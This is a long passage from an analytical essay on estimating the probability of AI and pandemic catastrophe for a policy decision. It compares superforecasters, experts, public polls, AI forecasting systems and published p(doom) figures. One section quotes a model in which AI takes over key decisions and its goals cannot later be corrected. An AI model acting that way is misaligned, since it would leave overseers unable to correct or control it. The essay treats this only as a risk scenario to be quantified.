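Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but it came only in AI. Their advantage on AI may reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

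Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule but didn't beat the trend rule. These results don't give the official a bound, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will have a perfect record until one happens.

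When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, it found no consistent relationship between accuracy and views on long-run risk, so the official can't settle the question by following the most accurate participants. The test isn't strong, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, so they could miss a real relationship.

More recent results on AI are consistent with the four in the table. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public were furthest off. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI researchers could be badly wrong too. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems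 was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A catastrophe would likewise be a consequence of AI rather than a capability, so the official shouldn't simply scale up the superforecasters' risk figures because AI improved faster than they expected.

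A survey after the tournament gives a better idea of how large the correction should be. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. On the same assumption, the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming this faster progress more than quadruples the superforecasters' figure, but the experts' figure is still six times as high, down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement is about what such AI would do, which the resolved questions didn't test.

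Neither group has a clear advantage on biology questions. In the study by Williams and colleagues, both groups' forecasts for the virology test were off by years. Superforecasters came closest in the trial of AI help with laboratory work, where a general sense of how beginners perform may be more useful than knowledge of viruses.

### Why waiting won't settle it soon

The official might hope that a few safe years will show which group was right. Each safe year does favour the group that gave the lower probability. If *p*S is the superforecasters' probability and *p*E the experts', a period without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by

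(1 − *p*S) / (1 − *p*E)

For 2030, the ratio is 0.9999 divided by 0.9965, or 1.0034. The last column of the table shows the result for an official who initially thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right.

| No AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters | Experts | Change in the odds | Confidence in superforecasters' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34% | 50.1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.5% | 51.1% |
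| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 11% | 52.7% |

A catastrophe before 2030 would be much more informative. It would favour the experts' figure by 35 to 1 and leave the official 97% confident in it, but by then it would be too late to buy the safeguard.

Other questions due to resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the odds in the experts' favour will be multiplied by nine; if he hasn't, the odds in the superforecasters' favour will rise by 8.8%, about 26 times the shift from reaching 2030 without a catastrophe. But the answer is evidence about who understood the pace of AI, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration found that even the best questions of this kind would remove little of the disagreement about risk.

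Forecasters could instead show their skill on many rare events of other kinds. If one group consistently gave probabilities of 0.01% and another 0.35%, it would take about 880 independent events, none of which happened, to produce odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. Few people would answer that many questions, but software could.

### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from data such as share prices and on questions from prediction markets. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

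Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters who made them worked mostly alone and seldom updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its own adjustment for the passage of time becomes less reliable each month. That benchmark isn't the only evidence of parity, though. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also cites the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, as evidence that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions.

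In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI forecasts of catastrophe on its AIRO dashboard. It reports the median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with only one model allowed from each family. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and writes a short justification, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute compared the first results with forecasts that LEAP's experts had made a few months earlier.

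| AI catastrophe by | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so at least three of the models must have given 4.5% or more. Adding AIRO would barely change the upper bound for an official who uses the XPT experts' 12% by 2100, but it would more than double the upper bound for one who had replaced that group with LEAP's experts.

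It isn't clear that these models' forecasts deserve such influence. None of AIRO's four models is among the systems that the institute named as matching superforecasters. Specialised systems often add their own methods for research and combining forecasts, and Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

On market questions, the benchmark also shows forecasters the current market price, which already sums up what many people think. They wouldn't have that help with a catastrophe. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested as of 11 August 2026 had reliably beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than recognizing when to keep the market price as the forecast. Data on AI takeover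 are also extremely sparse, and according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters think AI does well on questions with plenty of data but struggles with political judgment where data are sparse.

Without a market price, a model may rely on published opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the first of ESPAI's three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk considers the models' agreement unlikely to reflect independent judgment, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. More reasoning barely changed the estimates.

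More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. If they also forecast better, that is some reason to take the higher estimates seriously. But price is only a rough guide to capability, and newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones.

AI forecasters match people on ordinary questions, but they have shown the same weakness in forecasting AI, the subject that matters most here. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, which it then did. So there is little reason yet to think AI forecasters' skill transfers to unprecedented events better than human skill does.

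Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1997, ask it Tetlock's questions about borders and nuclear weapons, and score its 25-year forecasts immediately, which they can't do with people. They would have to make sure that the training text contained no later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that leaks of this kind or statistical noise could still explain existing claims of parity with human forecasters.

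Even a model that passed might not help the official estimate *r*, the share of the risk that the safeguard would remove. That requires answering a conditional question about how the future would differ with and without the safeguard. About a year ago the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the specialists Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem with a strategy game, where it can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. For now, an official who took *p* from AIRO would probably have to get *r* from people, who may be thinking of a different danger from the one *p* refers to.

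## Can public opinion supply a bound?

Educated members of the public did poorly on the 2022 tournament's short-run questions, and few people know much about AI or pathogens. But the public would pay for the official's safeguard and suffer if it failed, so leaving out their views needs some justification. Pollsters have asked people how worried they are about AI, whether they think it is likely to cause extinction and, occasionally, what probability they would give it. Only answers to the last question could serve as a bound.

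### Worry and likelihood

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates this as 73% believing there is a risk. This rewording does no harm as long as nobody infers from it how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 10% may not be, perhaps because she thinks nobody can do anything about it.

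Roser compared five surveys of randomly recruited Americans, and in all of them more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. That is a ratio of nearly six to one, up from about two to one in 2021. These questions were about AI in general, so the answers show that opinion has become more negative but not how likely people think extinction is.

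Small differences in wording matter here too. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that only 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. Anyone who fears extinction from AI should also fear it from technology, so YouGov's figure should be at least as high as Quinnipiac's 73%. But people can more easily worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that a technology "will cause" humanity's end. Timing may also have contributed to the gap, since Quinnipiac's poll followed a spate of warnings about rogue AI agents.

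Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that comes closer to asking for a probability. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, the median voter's probability is below 50%, which rules out very little. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and nearly everyone in the 27% left it out. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) says that people dismiss a rare disaster when it arouses little outrage and they focus on its low probability. But these voters had called extinction likely. They may expect it to be far off, or they may use "likely" loosely.

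Nobody seems to have asked the public Quinnipiac's question about engineered pandemics. The closest survey is *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), by the research group Rethink Priorities, which asked 1,452 adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Pandemics came up in 37% of answers and AI in 9%. The 37% excludes answers that specifically mentioned laboratory experiments or bioterrorism, which Elsey and Moss counted separately.

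Another 25% named asteroids and other cosmic events, almost three times the share that named AI. Yet Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid at about one in a million, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). Answers also depend on how the question is asked. When YouGov gave British respondents a list of causes to choose from, 17% picked AI.

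Emergent BioSolutions (2025), which sells vaccines against anthrax and smallpox, commissioned a survey of about 250 American policy opinion leaders, and 65% thought the likelihood of a biological attack on the United States was rising. The respondents don't represent the general public, and a rising risk can still be tiny.

### Probabilities in round numbers

In an earlier Rethink Priorities poll, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie E and Moss (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, they estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. But the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance.

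A safeguard that removes 10% of the risk would be worth up to 0.1% of the loss from a catastrophe if we use the public's most common answer, 1.5% if we use the median and 2.6% if we use the mean. An official could describe any of these three measures as "what the public thinks".

Other answers from the same period make it hard to take the 15% literally. In the same poll, 68% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. In a survey two months before, 66% said that extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", and 46% said the same about the next 50 years. Someone in that 46% could consistently give 15% by 2100 only by putting nearly all of the risk in the last quarter of the century. More likely, many people who think extinction very unlikely write down a number that doesn't sound large to them. Jamie E and Moss themselves warn that respondents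 may not grasp what their percentages imply.

People also prefer whole numbers. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online study from July 2018, 395 Americans typed a percentage into a box. For extinction from any cause within 50 years, 34% typed 0, 19% typed 1 and only 5% typed anything in between. A respondent who thinks the chance is one in a thousand will therefore probably type either 0 or a number ten times too high.

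At the other end, some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Suppose 20% of a sample do this and everyone else gives a considered answer, mostly well below 50%. The median of the whole sample is then at the 62.5th percentile of the considered answers, because 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Such answers usually raise the mean more than the median. In the 2018 study, the 13% of respondents who put extinction within 100 years at 50% or higher contributed at least 6.5 percentage points to a mean of 16%, while the median was 5%.

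Asking people how confident they are doesn't reveal which answers were guesses. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median confidence in the 100-year answer was 65, and the most common rating was 100. Yet 49 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Someone who enters 1% to mean "very unlikely" can be quite sure that extinction is very unlikely without having any view on whether 1% is the right number.

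Results had already varied widely in earlier studies. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked several online samples about extinction within 50 years, offering 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people saw identical wording, but their medians were 0.00001% and 1%, a 100,000-fold difference. The means across his studies ranged only from 11% to 18%. This pattern could occur if about half of each sample chose tiny numbers and the other half chose 1% or more, because a few answers could then move the median from one group to the other.

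In a survey of 2,073 people in four countries, published by Randle and Eckersley in 2015, the lowest possible answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "slight possibility". Of the respondents, 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 study.

### One chance in 15 million

The XPT's organisers found the most striking swing. Alongside the tournament, they surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

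| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Asking for a percentage makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99, which raises their estimates of small probabilities, while a list that runs to 1 in 10 million may lower them. Respondents' odds for extinction from any cause are close to the newborn's chance of becoming president, and perhaps they meant little more than "even less likely than that". Some may also have got the scale backwards, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes take a larger number after "1 in" to mean a larger risk.

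Neither of the two answers is clearly the real one. The graduates' odds look too low. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both gave a 0.004% chance, or 1 in 25,000, of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes, which have a long natural record. That is 600 times the graduates' odds of extinction from all causes together.

The percentages fit slightly better with the graduates' other answers, but those answers are inconsistent with each other. Williams reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2500 would mean about an 11% chance by 2100, roughly twice the 5% they gave. But they also expected only 9 billion more people to be born, a total humanity would reach by about 2092 at today's rate of about 130 million births a year. One reader of Williams's post suspected that respondents had imagined an extinction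 scenario and guessed a year.

Psychologists have found that people both overestimate and underestimate risks. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 study in which people greatly overestimated how often rare causes kill and underestimated how often common ones do. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. Any survey about extinction asks people to think about such a probability.

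A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, and to read either rare examples or common ones, such as a die landing on five. If the examples caused the drop, people who read that lightning kills 0.0003% of us would give tiny percentages too. If the format caused it, people answering in odds would give tiny answers even after reading common examples. This would show how format and examples affect people's answers, but not which answers are closest to the truth. Morris reports a plan to test forecasters' accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the real probabilities.

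### Would odds change the researchers' answers too?

Since a change of format can divide the graduates' median by 600,000, the official has to consider whether format may have affected everybody else's percentages too. Grace thinks the effect is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI. Besides her point that tiny probabilities would round to 0% or 1%, she notes that many researchers gave numbers much higher than 5%. If an answer of 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what an answer of 50% means. It would be strange for so many people to sincerely hold estimates above 10% and so few to hold estimates near 5%.

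Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. If people tended to settle on the lower numbers after seeing a few examples of rare events, those who had thought longest about advanced AI should give lower estimates. In ESPAI, they gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

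That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who are already worried think about the subject more. Greenberg's two medians are also a partial second case, since his list of options included several very small numbers. Still, the effect should be smaller among specialists, who usually have an opinion before anyone asks, and smaller still among superforecasters, who regularly work with probabilities.

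Even a much smaller effect on the experts would matter. Switching to odds lowered the graduates' estimate for AI by nearly six powers of ten. Lowering the AI experts' estimate by just one power of ten would take it from 3% to 0.3%, below the 0.4% threshold in the extinction version of the official's problem. ESPAI already assigns its wordings at random, so its organisers could easily have a few hundred researchers answer in odds.

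### An hour at Harvard

Public estimates can also change in one evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, was also the speaker, presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that.

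About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

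The 70% figure is poor evidence of what the public thinks, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk with that title. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in ESPAI gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removes most of the chance that governments step in. Only one of the seven ranges was below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was 4% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million.

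The pattern of changes is more useful. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well and people who didn't gave similar estimates. Afterwards, nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before that day raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Some newcomers may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. But if an hour's talk can change newcomers' estimates this much, a bound based on public opinion will depend on which speakers and books have lately had the public's attention.

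### Who decides how much risk to accept?

Suppose the official's range for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 runs from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, and the official now wants to include the public's estimates. The new range depends on which survey the official picks.

| Public median | Effect on the range |
|---|---|
| 2% (graduates, in percentages) | None |
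| 15% (American adults in 2023) | Upper bound rises fivefold |
| 1 in 30 million (graduates, in odds) | Lower bound falls by a factor of about 114,000 |

Most members of the public have no career in AI or biosecurity to protect, which is one argument for including them anyway. It has some appeal, since a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people without a professional bias can still make the same mistakes as each other, since most of them follow the same news. Their errors also don't run in a predictable direction that the official could correct for. The graduates gave extinction a higher probability than superforecasters did in 2022, while LEAP's public participants gave a smaller AI disaster a much lower probability than superforecasters did. An official who wants people with no stake in the field can ask superforecasters,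 who have a forecasting record.

The democratic argument is better. People whom a catastrophe could kill should have a say in whether their government runs the risk. But the argument doesn't apply to every quantity in the official's rule, which is that the safeguard is worth funding if *p* is above *c*/(*rL*). Both *c*, which includes how much it matters to lose hospital beds, and *L*, which is how bad a catastrophe would be, depend on values, and a virologist's values count for no more than anyone else's. The probability *p*, however, is a matter of fact that a vote can't change.

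Giving citizens a say over *L* can be enough to decide whether the safeguard is funded. If they think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as the ministry had assumed, the original safeguard's threshold falls from 4% to 2%, and the official should fund it even using the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13%.

Some polls already ask about acceptable risk, with questions people can answer without estimating a probability. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

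People's priorities don't seem to depend much on their probability estimates either. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the correlation between someone's estimate of extinction risk and the priority they wanted the government to give it was at most 0.19, so the estimates accounted for less than 4% of the variation in priorities. The official can therefore take people's priorities seriously without adopting their estimates. But when asked about one problem at a time, people may want the government to do more about nearly everything. Quinnipiac's question about standards is better because it includes a cost, though not its size.

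Values and beliefs are harder to separate in practice. A voter who wants the safeguard may think a catastrophe is likely, or may think it unlikely but too terrible to risk. If the official raises both *L* and *p* because voters are worried, the same worry counts twice. A better approach could be to tell people that the probability ranges from 4 to 30 chances in 1,000, using the same denominator throughout, and ask whether the money should go to the safeguard or to hospitals. The answers would probably still vary with the wording, but the official would be asking people what they want, which they know better than anyone else.

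Polls can also provide evidence about whether governments would fail to respond in time, which is one step towards a catastrophe. If 86% of voters would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety standards, a government that wants to act faces less resistance, and anyone estimating the probability of that failure should take this into account. Polls can inform pandemic estimates in the same way, since containment depends partly on whether people would stay at home if asked.

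## Can published estimates be collected into a range?

An official can set a range without commissioning a survey by using the lowest and highest published probabilities as bounds. Several collections make these probabilities easy to find, but the figures in them rarely refer to the same event.

### The main collections

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the median answers to an informal survey at a conference in Oxford.

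| Cause, by 2100 | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median probabilities of a billion deaths and of extinction are the same for AI but differ by a factor of 100 for natural pandemics, so an official who confuses the two outcomes makes a far bigger mistake about pandemics. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though they note that some may have meant zero. If a quarter of the participants had left a question blank to mean zero, the median with those zeros included would be at the 33rd percentile of the recorded answers.

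In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The researchers also found that people who study existential risk often repeat poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

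Aird (2020), then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, combined the figures from that review with others in a public database. He warns that most estimates in a category are not estimates of exactly the same thing, and that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers, so repeated figures add little evidence.

Other collections list famous people's "p(doom)", their probability that AI will lead to disaster. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, mixes individuals' estimates with survey averages and the risk of playing Russian roulette in its *List of p(doom) values*. It acknowledges that definitions differ and that people often give no time frame. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a similar warning and marks people who build or fund AI systems.

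Such warnings are easy to lose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) puts figures from PauseAI's list in one column, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The column includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 and Dario Amodei's 10–25%, which is not specifically an estimate for extinction by that date.

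### What has to match

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the higher of those numbers in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when asked for his p(doom), he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described this as the chance of a "society-ending disaster", which is more specific than what he said. Fortune (2023) had quoted him as seeing a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI "will go wrong". The two statements describe different outcomes and neither has a deadline, so the higher number may not mean that he became more worried.

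Before putting two figures in one range, the official should check that both refer to the same outcome, deadline and cause, under the same conditions. Here are four published figures, with what each implies about human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Figure | Outcome and cause | Deadline | Implied chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | At most 10% from unaligned AI |
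| James Fodor, 0.05% | The same, by one route | About 2120 | At most 0.05% by that route |
| Dario Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | At most 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |

Ord's and Fodor's estimates can be put in one range because Fodor was replying to Ord and used the same cause and period. The range is 0.05% to 10%, a factor of 200. But Fodor left out some ways disaster could happen, and he asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously.

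The other two figures only set limits. Amodei's estimate of the chance of extinction is at most 25%, assuming that he would count extinction as things going really badly, but it could be almost anything below that. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a figure of "over 10%" in September 2026, during a week when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), there was an online panic about such numbers. His figure is for a narrow outcome with an early deadline, so his estimate for extinction by 2100 must be higher than 10%, but he didn't say how much higher. Officials can therefore use 10% as a lower bound on his estimate, but not as an upper bound.

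Converting the estimates to the same deadline doesn't solve the problem. If the risk Hubinger estimates were exactly 10% a decade and stayed constant, the cumulative risk would reach about 54% by 2100. But he may expect the next ten years to be the most dangerous, in which case 54% is far too high.

Old figures can also look current. Growiec and Prettner's paper quotes a range of 5–50% from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but the range comes from a 2011 interview.

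The conditions attached to an estimate are the easiest part to miss. Some lists give 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. That range comes from a 2022 post in which he imagined that powerful AI would arrive very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that it would or wouldn't take over. He was describing which views he found reasonable, so neither number is his estimate.

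Two people can even mean the same thing by doom, give the same probability and still disagree. Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into four steps: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), it takes over key decisions (*p*₂), its goals conflict with human welfare (*p*₃) or, if they don't at first, nobody can correct it when they later go wrong (*p*₄). Then

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

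Setting all four terms to 50% gives about 19%. The result is about the same if AI is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of having bad goals and a 50% chance of being impossible to correct. Growiec and Prettner made up these values as illustrations, and they know of no expert who has estimated the four terms.

If such AI arrives, the risk rises to 37.5% on the first view but stays at about 19% on the second. A safeguard that made AI fully correctable would remove a third of the risk on the first view and 54% on the second. Someone who publishes only "about 20%" leaves out what the official needs to estimate *r*.

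### Who gets into a collection

A researcher's estimate that AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone is newsworthy, whereas a researcher who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to work out a number and may think doing so is silly. Beard and colleagues add that the media and policymakers readily accept an individual's estimate when it comes from a well-known academic.

Careful people may also decline to give a number, and a list of probabilities would leave them out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is an assessment that the US Congress required and the research organisation RAND carried out. Its summary gives yearly odds for supervolcanoes but calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

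On pandemics, some experts will give their views only in private. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked infectious-disease experts whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. At first they disputed that it ever could. When he pressed them for a fundamental reason, only one still called it impossible, expecting public-health measures always to work. None would let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

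Some people on these lists also don't want to be there. Yudkowsky is near the top of most of them, but the website for his book with Nate Soares, If Anyone Builds It, has a note on its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objecting to assigning a p(doom).

Even if everyone were equally likely to publish, the lowest and highest figures would depend on how many people answered. Drawing people at random from the bell curve in the earlier example of a worried field, where opinions centre on 1%, typically gives the following extremes.

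| People who answer | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 42% |

With a threshold of 4%, a maxmin official who found five estimates would usually refuse the safeguard, and one who found ten would usually fund it, even though the underlying opinions are the same. A more diligent search therefore makes this official look more cautious, which is a flaw in a method of setting bounds.

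One person can also supply several figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%, but that he lowers it to 10–20% after considering what others think. The lower figure is probably his better forecast, but an official who also consults those other people should use the higher one to avoid counting their opinions twice. PauseAI's list also includes the average from a 2021 survey of 44 safety researchers, some of whom may also be listed individually.

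### What data add for pandemics

Pandemics have a historical record, so published estimates don't have to rest entirely on opinion. In 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various threats would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. For natural pandemics, they began with four cases in the past century (COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968), which gives

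1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 ≈ 33.5%

They then settled on 22%. Better treatments and the lessons of COVID-19 were reasons to go lower, while global travel and public resistance to restrictions were reasons to go higher. A reader who disagrees can start from 33.5% and adjust it differently. To do the same with Ord's 0.01% for an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic, a reader would first have to work out how he got it.

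The base rate also involved judgment, because a window of exactly 100 years narrowly excludes the 1918 influenza. Starting the window in 1918 adds a fifth case and raises the result to about 38%.

A million deaths is far short of the 800 million that would count as a catastrophe. To estimate the chance of an event that large, modellers assume that the sizes of events follow a particular curve, fit it to the smaller events on record and extend it. Beard and colleagues report that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did this for biological warfare and terrorism in 2017 using a power law, under which the chance of exceeding *D* deaths is proportional to *D*^−α. Bagus assumed an exponential distribution for influenza, which makes extreme events much rarer than a power law does.

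The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Under a power law, a pandemic that kills 800 million is 800^−α times as likely as one that kills a million. If the smaller pandemic has Samotsvety's 22% chance in a decade, the larger one has a chance of about 0.8% if α is 0.5 and 0.03% if α is 1. An exponential distribution with an average of 10 million deaths makes the larger pandemic's chance practically zero. It is hard to tell from the historical record which curve is right. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million and say that the Black Death killed a third of Europe. Someone who counts deaths as a share of population and goes back to the fourteenth century may have one case near the threshold for a catastrophe, while someone who starts in 1900 has none.

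Expert judgment and extrapolation from data give very different estimates for deliberate release. In Aird's database, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism is 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% a century. Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics is more than 150 times as high, though it also covers accidents. Extrapolating from past attacks means assuming that future attackers will have similar aims and abilities, but Ord worries that biotechnology will give small groups abilities nobody has had before. More data on past attacks wouldn't settle that disagreement. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence about the risk from laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens.

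Samotsvety's forecast for biological weapons was 2.2%, with individual answers between 2% and 2.5%, while the group's forecasts for AI ran from 1% to 40%. The closer agreement on biological weapons is weak evidence of firmer knowledge, because only three people gave a figure and the comments behind those figures cite events as old as the siege of Caffa in 1346, when the attackers used the bodies of plague victims as weapons. The group's categories also overlap, so the official shouldn't add its figures together.

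Using the same model doesn't guarantee similar answers. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research would accidentally start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment would then fail, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A range that wide is useless as a set of bounds, but readers can use the model to see which inputs to argue about.

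### Are the numbers worth collecting?

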